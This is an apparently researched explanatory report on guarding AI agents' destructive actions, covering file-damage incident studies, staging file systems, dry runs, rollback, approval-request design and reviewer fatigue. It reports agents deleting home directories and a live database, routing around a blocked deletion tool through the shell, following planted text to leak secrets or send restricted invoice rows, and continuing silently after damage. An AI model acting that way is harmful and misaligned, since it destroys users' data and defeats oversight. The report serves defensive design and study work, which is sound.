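Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a copy-on-write system for files after studying how agents damage them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the issue trackers of coding agents. ("YOLO mode" is a common name for running an agent without approval requests.) Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a flaw without showing damage. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

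They attributed the failures to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105. A report can have several causes:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 | Asked to delete a file named "~", the agent deleted the user's home directory |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | The instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session |
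| The model followed planted text | 21 | The agent leaked secrets |
| The harness's checks failed | 147 | The harness blocked its own deletion tool, and the agent used the shell |
| The harness's policy was too rigid | 130 | A user disabled delete protection for one cleanup, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| The user had approved everything in advance | 80 | The harness ran every command without asking |
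| The approval request didn't show the effects | 31 | A routine setup command ran whatever code was in its script |

Many of the harness failures happened because the harness checked the text of a command instead of its effects, and many different commands can delete a file.

Among the 207 reports of harm or working attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. A gate that checks only for deletions would miss the largest group. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so a harness can't rely on it to report the damage. These figures cover only what people chose to report, so they don't show how often agents damage files.

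### A file system that stages changes

The researchers' system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk. A session works like this:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts new and changed files in a separate store and records deletions and renames, but leaves the original files alone. The agent sees the files as if the changes were real.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
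3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an agent's reading of a password. YoloFS therefore pauses certain reads until the user allows them, and it protects the user's home directory by default. The user can save each decision as a rule for that path, and the rule applies to any command that tries to read the path.

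Programmers often use Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, to undo an agent's mistakes. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete Git's history. OverlayFS, a Linux feature that stages changes, copies a whole file when an agent renames it. It also failed at about 50 snapshots in the researchers' tests. YoloFS stores names separately from contents, so a rename copies nothing.

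To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a program that should only check code for errors deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the original files stayed intact in all 11 tasks, and the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight.

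In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as normal. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for ordinary deployment. A user could still have rejected these changes, but the tests included no human reviewers, so they didn't measure how many users would have noticed. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. A large build can change thousands of files, and one missing source file would be much harder to spot among them.

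On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. The test software allowed every request, so this result shows that YoloFS reduces the number of requests but doesn't show whether people answer them better. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 by running commands in a sandbox first. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system except for the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

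YoloFS stages only files. If a command calls the cloud provider's API to delete a volume, the provider deletes it immediately, and discarding the session restores the local files but not the volume. Read protection could still stop the agent from reading a forgotten token. However, in these tests YoloFS allowed reads inside the project without asking, so it might not protect a token left there.

### Why a preview can be wrong

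A preview can go out of date before the real run, just as a checked condition can. HashiCorp warns of this for speculative plans, which Terraform calculates without saving. Suppose an engineer looks at such a plan at 10:00 and the agent runs `apply` at 11:00. Terraform calculates a new plan, which may include deletions that the engineer never saw. Saving the plan narrows this gap:

```
terraform plan -out=cleanup.tfplan
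terraform apply cleanup.tfplan
```

Terraform's `apply` command makes only the changes in the saved plan, according to HashiCorp. It also rejects an outdated plan, and a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how. Terraform keeps a record of the resources it manages. Each version of the record has a "lineage", which identifies the series it belongs to, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new version. The plan file contains both values, and `apply` proceeds only if they match those of the latest record. If the plan has serial 87 and a colleague's Terraform run has since raised the record's serial to 88, `apply` stops with an error. According to *modes and options*, HashiCorp's hosted service discards outdated plans automatically.

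This test compares Terraform's records and doesn't check the cloud resources. If a colleague attaches the volume to a machine through the provider's dashboard, the serial stays at 87 and Terraform accepts the plan. The provider still needs to check for attachments when it receives the deletion request.

According to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, Terraform runs a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so the harness has to place its gate between `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`. It should also keep the plan file where the agent can't replace it and nobody else can read it, since the file can contain passwords in plain text.

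A preview can also be wrong because the dry run uses different code from the real run. A cleanup tool may have one routine that lists old files and another that deletes them. If a later update changes only the second, the tool may delete files that the preview didn't list.

Kubernetes avoids most of this problem by sending dry-run and real requests through the same stages. But some admission controllers also change things outside the request, so a dry run that triggered them could have real effects. *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, required developers to check every built-in controller for this. For other controllers, the server relies on the author to declare that dry runs are safe, and it rejects the dry run if the declaration is missing. A dry run could still do damage if the declaration is false.

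Finally, a change can trigger a script whose effects the preview doesn't include. Terraform configurations can contain provisioners, which are scripts that run when Terraform creates or destroys a resource. HashiCorp's *Perform post-apply operations* warns that Terraform can't predict what they will do. *Provisioners*, in the documentation for Terraform's open-source offshoot OpenTofu, explains that this is because a script can in principle take any action. A plan might list one volume for deletion while a script attached to that volume deletes its snapshots first. The harness can refuse any agent-written configuration that contains provisioners.

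### Messages and payments

Before an agent sends an email or makes a payment, the harness can show a person the email's recipient and text or the payment's payee and amount. It can't do a dry run of either action, because the effect takes place in somebody else's mailbox or bank account. A trial email sent to a customer affects them just as a real one would. A payment service's test mode can confirm that a request has the right format, but it moves no money and can't show whether the payee should receive any.

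The harness can delay such actions until the rest of the task is complete. The system in *Cordon* (2026) makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. If an agent drafts 40 emails saying that a cleanup is complete and the cleanup then fails, the emails are not sent.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides effects more finely. Its system holds back any effect that can wait, allows reversible outside effects but tries to reverse them if the task fails, and blocks irreversible ones until the transaction commits. The paper reports that this stops irreversible actions from taking effect early if the system has classified them correctly. The protection therefore depends on an accurate inventory of tools.

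An outbox doesn't work when the agent needs a reply. If the volume agent has to ask an owner whether a volume is still in use, it must send the question before it can finish the task. The developer then has to split the work into two tasks, one that ends with the question and one that begins with the answer.

Restarting an agent can also make it repeat an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the harness cuts the context back to before an email was sent, the model has no record of it and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, lists such duplicated actions among the known failures. The harness should keep its own log of everything that has left the system and check it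 before sending anything.

### Getting data back afterwards

Patil and colleagues designed GoEX around checking results after the agent has acted. In 2024, people usually approved an agent's code or commands before they ran, but the researchers argued that judging an outcome is often much easier than reading code. This approach is safe only if the user can undo the action. For example, they proposed saving a local copy of an email before deleting it, since the mail service may not allow an undo. Where no undo exists, they relied on "damage confinement", limiting in advance what the agent can reach. They also urged online services to offer dry runs, so that users could see a result before it became final. The paper doesn't measure how often the reversals work.

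Soft deletion is the simplest form of undo. The service marks a record as deleted and hides it, and removing the mark restores it. Every program that reads the data has to filter out marked records, or they will reappear in reports and searches. Marked records also still take up space, and privacy law may require the company to erase some of them. A separate operation therefore has to delete them permanently, and the agent shouldn't have permission to run it.

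With delayed deletion, the service accepts the request but waits before carrying it out, as Railway now does for 48 hours. If a volume keeps working during the delay, nobody has a reason to look for a mistake. It is better to make the volume unavailable at once and keep its data, so that anyone who depends on it finds out while the company can still cancel the deletion.

In those of Zhong and colleagues' reports that record whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest never did. These figures probably make short delays look better than they are, because people can't report a loss they haven't discovered.

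If nobody stops a deletion in time, the company needs the copy that its contract requires, kept in a backup account that the agent can't access. A program in that account can fetch the data, so the agent's machine needs no credential for the backups. The program has to keep older versions, because a backup that only mirrors the current data will copy the deletion too. In the file reports with a known outcome, 23% of cases ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss, such as the loss of work that a programmer hadn't yet committed to Git.

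### Compensating actions

A company can't always restore an earlier state, especially when a task involves several services. It may still be able to offset an action with a new one, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps (T₁, T₂, T₃, ...) and gives each a compensating action (C₁, C₂, C₃, ...). If T₃ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, running C₂ and then C₁.

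*Agentic Transaction* (2026) allows either rollback or compensation when an agent's task fails, but compensation can leave people worse off. A rollback removes a change before anyone else has seen it, whereas compensation such as a refund comes after the customer has gone without the money and may have needed it for rent.

Compensating actions can be destructive themselves. Suppose the volume agent takes a snapshot (T₁), removes the volume from the nightly backup schedule (T₂) and deletes the volume (T₃). If T₃ appears to fail, the compensating action C₂ puts the volume back on the schedule and C₁ deletes the snapshot to save money. But if the provider deleted the volume and its reply was lost, C₁ destroys the last copy of the data. The harness should find out whether T₃ took effect before it compensates, and each compensating call should pass through the same gates as any other call.

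Someone also has to write the compensating actions, and *POLAR* describes two systems that automate part of this work. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when the system sets up the task. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and an "undo agent" reverses them. *POLAR* criticises both because an auditor can check the rollback only after the task has run. Its own method rates how reversible each action is before the agent takes it.

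GoEX also has a model write the reversing calls for online services. It then records whether each reversal worked, so that the model should be wrong at most once for each kind of call. Even one failure is unacceptable when the call deletes a volume, so Patil and colleagues let developers supply a list of reversals they have checked and restrict the agent to actions on that list. Correctly pairing a tool with one that reverses it can still leave out necessary details. For example, deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, but the call also has to specify how many messages to delete.

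Few research systems offer dry runs, previews or recoverable changes. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, 27 had some way to roll back changes. The count covers publications, so it doesn't show how common such features are in commercial products.

### Deleting a volume in stages

The cloud provider may offer neither a dry run nor a rollback for deleting a volume. The company can still build a preview and a delay into its own tool server:

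1. The agent calls `delete_staging_volume`. The server reads the provider's records and lists everything the deletion would remove. If the list contains anything except the volume, the server refuses the call.
2. The server marks the volume for deletion and stops anyone from attaching it. It then sends the registered owner the date of the deletion and a link to cancel it.
3. The volume stays on the disk for 14 days. The agent's credential allows it to mark a volume but not to delete one.
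4. After 14 days, a separate program with its own credential checks the contract's conditions again and deletes the volume.

The agent's part in this process is reversible, but the company has to pay for two more weeks of storage. The company still has to limit how many volumes the agent can mark at once, because making a hundred of them unavailable could stop work in staging. The list in the first step will also be wrong if the provider keeps backups inside the volume and its records don't show this.

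The message to the owner won't help a colleague who is away for a month, so the snapshot in the backup account has to outlast the longest absence the company wants to allow for.

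## What an approval request must show and authorise

The company's inventory lets the volume agent delete a staging volume that has a recent snapshot, but only if a person approves. Before the harness requests approval, the tool server checks the contract and lists everything the deletion would remove. This work is wasted if the engineer sees only "Allow `delete_staging_volume`?" above two buttons, if her click permits a different call from the one she looked at, or if the agent can click for her.

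### What products show today

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent systems from their public documentation, as of April 2026. Fifteen of them pause to ask for approval while the agent is working. The survey distinguishes six kinds of display, and each leaves something for the person to find out:

| What the request shows | Examples | What the person still has to find out |
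|---|---|---|
| Little more than "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default | Almost everything |
| The text of the command or call | Claude Code by default | What the command will do |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI when it asks for wider permissions | Whether the task needs it |
| The changes to a file, line by line | Claude Code for file edits, Devin for finished code | Effects outside the file |
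| An outline of the plan | Devin before it starts | The individual calls |
| A summary that opens to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Whatever the person doesn't open |

Approval requests show the most detail for less common actions, such as file edits and whole plans. Most requests are for a single command and show only its text, which people who don't program usually can't judge. Individual entries may be incomplete or out of date, because documentation can leave out features and these products change quickly.

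Programmers can't always judge a command from its text. A UT Austin lecture on the Replit deletion of July 2025 shows the agent running `npm run db:push`, which applied a destructive change to the live database. The missing safeguards the lecture lists include showing a human the exact change before it runs. An approval request containing only the command would not have fixed this, because the command doesn't identify which tables the change would destroy. For a destructive call, the request also has to include the preview.

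### Text generated from the call

The harness should generate the approval request from the pending tool call. If the agent writes the request, any misunderstanding it has of the task will appear in both the call and the description. An agent that mistakes `stg-17c0be22` for an abandoned test disk will describe it that way in the request, and the engineer will have nothing to check the description against. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that language models acting as reviewers refused 98% of harmful calls when shown a description generated from the call, compared with 30% when shown the agent's description.

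Trusted code, which the agent can't change, should therefore copy the tool's name and arguments from the stored call. It should look up the volume's owner, size and snapshots in the company's records and put everything into a fixed template. The agent's explanation can still be useful because it may reveal that the agent has misread the task. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation of a small open-source project, puts the agent's stated intent in a separate field with a length limit. Other fields hold the action, its likely impact and the procedure for undoing it, or a marker that no such procedure exists. The company could use a similar layout, with the agent's text below the facts and labelled as unverified.

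The request must also show every argument that matters. A database tool might take the name of a database and an option to delete its backups. A request that shows only the name is accurate but hides the more dangerous argument. The safest rule is to show every argument except those the tool's developer has marked as harmless. This is easy for narrow tools because they have few arguments. If a call covers too many objects to list, the harness should split it into smaller calls instead of cutting off the list. It also shouldn't shorten identifiers, because two of them may differ only in the characters it leaves out.

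### Permission for one exact call

European payment rules deal with a simpler version of the same problem. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the rules require a remote payment's authentication code to be linked to its amount and payee. The payer must see both while authenticating, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Under this requirement, called dynamic linking, a code for paying 40 euros to a bookshop can't authorise a payment of 400 euros or a payment to somebody else.

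A payment has two details that nearly always matter, but the important details of a tool call depend on the tool. For an email they include the recipients, the text and the attachments. For a deletion they include the account and every option that widens the effect. The approval therefore has to cover the whole call, a property known as effect binding. The company can achieve it in six steps:

1. The harness adds the account and region to the model's call, checks the result and stores it.
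2. It writes the stored call in a canonical form, so that equal calls always produce identical text. JSON allows the same arguments in any order and with any spacing. A published standard, RFC 8785, fixes the order, removes the spaces and prescribes how to write numbers.
3. It computes a digest of this text with a hash function such as SHA-256. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.
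4. It generates the request from the stored call. If the engineer approves, the harness saves the digest with her identity, the version of the company's policy, an expiry time and a nonce (a value that it never uses again).
5. Just before execution, it recomputes the digest and compares it with the approved one. It also checks the expiry time and marks the nonce as used, in one indivisible step.
6. It runs the stored call. The model does not write the call again, so it has no chance to write a different one.

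For the volume agent, the canonical form might be:

```json
{"account":"main","region":"eu-1","tool":"delete_staging_volume","version":41,"volume":"stg-17c0be22"}
```

The digest can't show whether a colleague attached the volume while the request was awaiting approval, so the call also includes the volume's version number for the provider to check.

An approval request has two time limits, one on how long it waits for an answer and one on how long an approval can be used. An example policy in Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents sets a 30-minute approval timeout for deleting a user record. If nobody answers in time, the harness should treat the request as refused.

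Kodathala and colleagues also describe ADR 0030, Microsoft's specification for action-bound approval. It requires the system to hash the action in RFC 8785 form, use up the approval when the action runs, and block the action if a check fails. Each log entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so that later tampering shows. A language model's output doesn't count as human approval. But whoever builds the surrounding system decides how to display the request and where the approver responds, so a company could follow the specification and still show its engineers the agent's description of the action.

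The specification does not require the approver to sign anything. A signature made with a key on the approver's own device would let an outside auditor verify the approval without trusting the company's log. Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), neither of which is a standard, include signatures. In *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), the approver signs the action's hash together with the policy, the initiator's identity, a nonce and an expiry time. The token in *OASNT* (2026) also contains a digest of the text that the person read. If a deletion turns out to be a mistake, an auditor can then determine whether the request was misleading or the engineer overlooked something it showed.

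Binding fails if any route to execution skips it. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), an engineering record in the documentation of a web publishing system, describes two such faults in software that runs agents. One interface used a digest to detect when a reviewer was approving something out of date, but another received no digest. The software also logged a warning and continued if it failed to save an approval, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. The check therefore belongs at the point of execution, which every interface must go through, and the call must stop if the record can't be saved.

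Effect binding also rules out the "always allow" button that many products offer to reduce approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues note that each click lets more calls run without approval, and they found only two systems that let anyone narrow these permissions later. For a destructive tool, a standing permission should be a written rule with limits on environment, number of calls and duration.

### Keeping approval and credential away from the agent

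If the engineer answers in a chat that the agent can also write to, the harness can't verify that the "yes" came from her. The same is true if she approves by clicking a button in a browser the agent controls. The harness should accept answers only through a channel the agent can't use, such as an app on her phone or a website that requires a login the agent doesn't have.

The agent must also be unable to carry out the action without asking. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that the person who approved a code change used to hold the credential needed to apply it. With agents, a person may approve the change while the agent holds the credential, so the agent can act without approval. Their design gives the credential to a separate program, the commit adapter, which runs an irreversible action only after checking an approval record.

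The process begins with a plan that shows every path the task may take and the approval each path requires. A transaction manager fixes the version of the company's policy and the current state of a ledger, a log to which programs can add entries but whose existing entries they can't change. The reviewer sees a stored bundle of evidence, and the decision goes into the ledger with a hash of the approved item. The adapter then checks four conditions:

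- The run followed a path in the plan and passed the approval required on that path.
- The decision was made under the fixed policy version and ledger state.
- The item about to take effect has the approved hash.
- If the decision came from an automatic rule or reused an earlier approval, the policy's conditions for doing so hold.

The first condition requires more than a matching digest. The company might let an engineer approve deletions of her own team's volumes but require the registered owner's approval for all others. If the run needed the owner's approval, the engineer's isn't enough, even if it names the right volume. When a reviewer edits an item before approving it, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result. The adapter can use a decision only once in each transaction. If the service fails to respond, the adapter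 retries with an idempotency key derived from the approval record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the records and the plan checker but not a working agent. The checker classified all 999 artificial plans correctly, including those with a missing or misplaced approval. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The hashes matched in all 252,386 cases where the data included the approved item. These tests show that the records are feasible, but not that the design would stop an agent trying to get around it. The researchers acknowledge that coding tools typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, which would let an agent bypass the adapter.

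The past decisions also show why reusing approvals is risky. The researchers simulated reusing an earlier decision whenever a later case had the same recorded context. This would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews for code changes. It would have avoided 72.0% for writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those skipped cases the person had decided differently. Writers may accept a phrase once and reject it the next time as a matter of taste, so the 38% figure may not apply to deletions. But even when the recorded context is identical, it can omit what the person based the decision on.

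### When the harm lies in earlier steps

An approval request can describe a call completely and still fail to show what makes it harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so someone can see the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original instruction.

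The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests involving email, cloud documents or purchasing, which gave 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were legitimate and six violated the user's instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
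|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instruction and a log of all steps in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quotes the user's instruction and shows the exact action. A sentence above the buttons connects the action to the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the auditor. The interface highlights the steps that support this sentence, and the reviewer can open them. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

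Most of the improvement came from adding information. When the same information was organised, unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120, but this difference may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

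Legitimate approvals also fell, by 5.9 points from the first interface to the last. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points, so people weren't simply refusing everything more often. The balance would be different in a real company, where few requests are harmful. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and the same rates applied, the last interface would prevent about three more harmful approvals than the first, but it would also cause about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and add almost five hours of reviewing. Those extra refusals and hours are justified for deleting a database but not for renaming a file. The rates would probably change too, because people who rarely see a harmful request may stop looking for one.

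The organised interface didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People using it approved 7 of 30 such requests, the same number as those who saw the log. One sentence may be too short to explain that a file was derived from restricted data through another file. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so approval shouldn't be the only protection for data the company can't replace.

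### The monitor behind the sentence

The volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. In real use, software has to work these out, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does so without a language model. It records each call the agent makes and tracks the lineage of every file, meaning the sources that went into it. If the agent creates a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the lineage L of all of them:

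L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The monitor may list a source whose contents the agent didn't copy, but it won't drop a sensitive source it has recorded. Before an important action, it compares the expected effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means its records are incomplete.

In a test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. It detected 95.0% of the violations that were visible in the call itself and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps. The second figure fell to 60.0% without lineage tracking and to 37.5% when the monitor didn't compare actions with the user's instruction, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for that comparison. The same figure fell to 75.0% under attacks adapted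 to the monitor and to 63.8% when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Two small agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. Blocking both violations and unknown cases reduced those counts to 6 and 7, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every unknown case cut completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

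These results suggest asking a person when the monitor can't determine whether a call is a violation. If it can establish a violation, blocking the call is safer than asking someone who might approve it. If it returns "unknown", the harness can ask the engineer and show her which information is missing. Hossain and colleagues propose this division but haven't tested it. They also haven't tested whether people notice when the monitor's statement is wrong. A confidently worded false statement above the buttons could do more harm than a plain log.

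### The request for one volume

Suppose the engineer told the volume agent to clear out old staging volumes but keep anything the payments team still needs. The harness could show her this request:

```
DELETE STAGING VOLUME stg-17c0be22

Your instruction:  "Clear out old staging volumes, but keep
                   anything the payments team still needs."
Consequence:       A volume owned by the payments team becomes
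                   unavailable now. Its data is erased on
                   21 October unless someone cancels.
Account, region:   main, eu-1
Last changed:      2 October
Attached to:       nothing
Recovery:          snapshot from 03:00 today, in the backup account
Identifier from:   list_volumes

Agent's explanation (unverified): "Unused test disk."

[ Refuse ]   [ Approve this deletion once ]
```

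The volume satisfies its contract, because nothing is attached and a recent snapshot exists. No code can decide whether the payments team still needs it, but the engineer can see that the team changed it five days ago and ask them. She would have no reason to ask if she saw only the agent's explanation. The harness takes the owner's name from the company's records, so the request will show the wrong owner if the volume has a new owner and nobody has updated the records.

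The median time per request with the organised interface in the study was 33 seconds. At that rate, the engineer would need 55 minutes to approve a cleanup of 100 volumes one by one.

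## When to ask a person, and how well people decide

Besides taking those 55 minutes, the requests become easy to approve carelessly. By the eightieth volume the engineer has probably stopped reading, and a request to delete something valuable looks much like the 79 before it. People give each answer less thought the more often software asks, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Some people turn the requests off altogether. Zhong and colleagues explain that users who choose "YOLO mode" accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

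Phone and browser prompts had the same problem before agent prompts did. In research that Hossain and colleagues review, few Android users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The design of a browser warning strongly affected whether people heeded it, but people can pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

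### Why people miss rare dangers

Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so the reviewer rarely sees a harmful one. Psychologists have studied this situation in people who search luggage X-rays for weapons or medical scans for tumours. In some experiments, people missed about 10% of the targets when targets were common and 30% to 40% or more when they were rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect.

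Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and she refuses if the impression exceeds a threshold. Harmless requests average 0 on this scale and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1:

| Her threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

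If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 avoids about 135 unnecessary refusals but lets three or four more harmful calls through. That may be a sensible trade when mistakes do little damage, but it is a very bad one when a single mistake can destroy a database.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by a large amount (1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The shift wasn't reliably smaller for radiologists and security officers than for novices, so hiring more experienced reviewers may not help. The largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. The participants were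 also searching images, which is a different task from reading a command.

Researchers disagree about what causes these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Either explanation is a reason to cut harmless requests, since doing so makes harmful ones a larger share of the total and gives the reviewer's attention less time to drift.

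Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue could make more oversight less safe. His simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C requests and then gets worse. At request number ℓ, the probability of a catch is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at request 50 and a fifth from request 65 onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions he had labelled by hand, most of them difficult cases. Asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of them, chosen by a model's risk score, let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions ran without a request. The result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, so it shows how asking less could be safer, but not how often it is best to ask real people.

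### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request was safe.

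Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model reviewing the same commands blocked 89% of them.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

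The comparison shows that people answer the two kinds of request differently, so a plan at least has a better chance of getting their attention. Most requests probably deserve approval, so the 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. A user may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and she loses little by asking for a new one, so the 39% isn't proof that people catch dangers in plans.

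The experiment's results call for caution. Anthropic published them to justify making automated review the default, which gave the company an interest in a low human score. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. Those who had answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

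But even if developers were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still approve more than half of such commands. Fatigue can't be the whole problem either, because the figure was only 17% even early in a session. Many testers evidently weren't checking requests closely from the start.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

People did much better in Yan's August 2026 study. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant as it handled email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

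One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For another 44, a model had approved eight necessary actions in advance, so they decided only the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. The last 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. With standing rules, the share blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Most of the rules left the decision until the action came up, as participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In the standing-rules group, 148 unwanted actions ran, and participants had approved 133 of them by hand.

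Choosing "ask" only postpones a decision, so it doesn't explain why these participants then decided worse. When a request for one of the seven unwanted actions appeared, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Some of the stricter participants had already blocked actions with "never" and so saw fewer requests. That could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because about 60% of unwanted actions ran in the rules group and about 40% in the other group. Writing rules may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them, but the study can't test this. Participants reported about the same sense of control in all three groups, so a company can't judge its approval system by asking users whether they feel in charge.

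A "never" rule for a broad category can block actions the task needs. A rule against all deletions would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, which the task required. But every action that read private data was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category. They couldn't know what the assistant would try, whereas a company writing rules for one narrow agent knows a good deal about what the job requires.

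The study found little evidence that fewer requests alone lead to better decisions. People who saw only ten requests blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than those who saw all 18. However, 18 decisions took only about two and a half minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue to build up.

### Why the results differ

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which the way a request presented its information affected people's decisions, provides a third set of results:

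| | Anthropic | Yan, deciding every action | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Paid professional testers | People outside the software industry | Volunteers from social media |
| Their main task | Coding | Supervising an assistant | Reviewing requests |
| Requests per person | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmful or unwanted requests | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| What they read | A command | A plain-language description | One of four displays |
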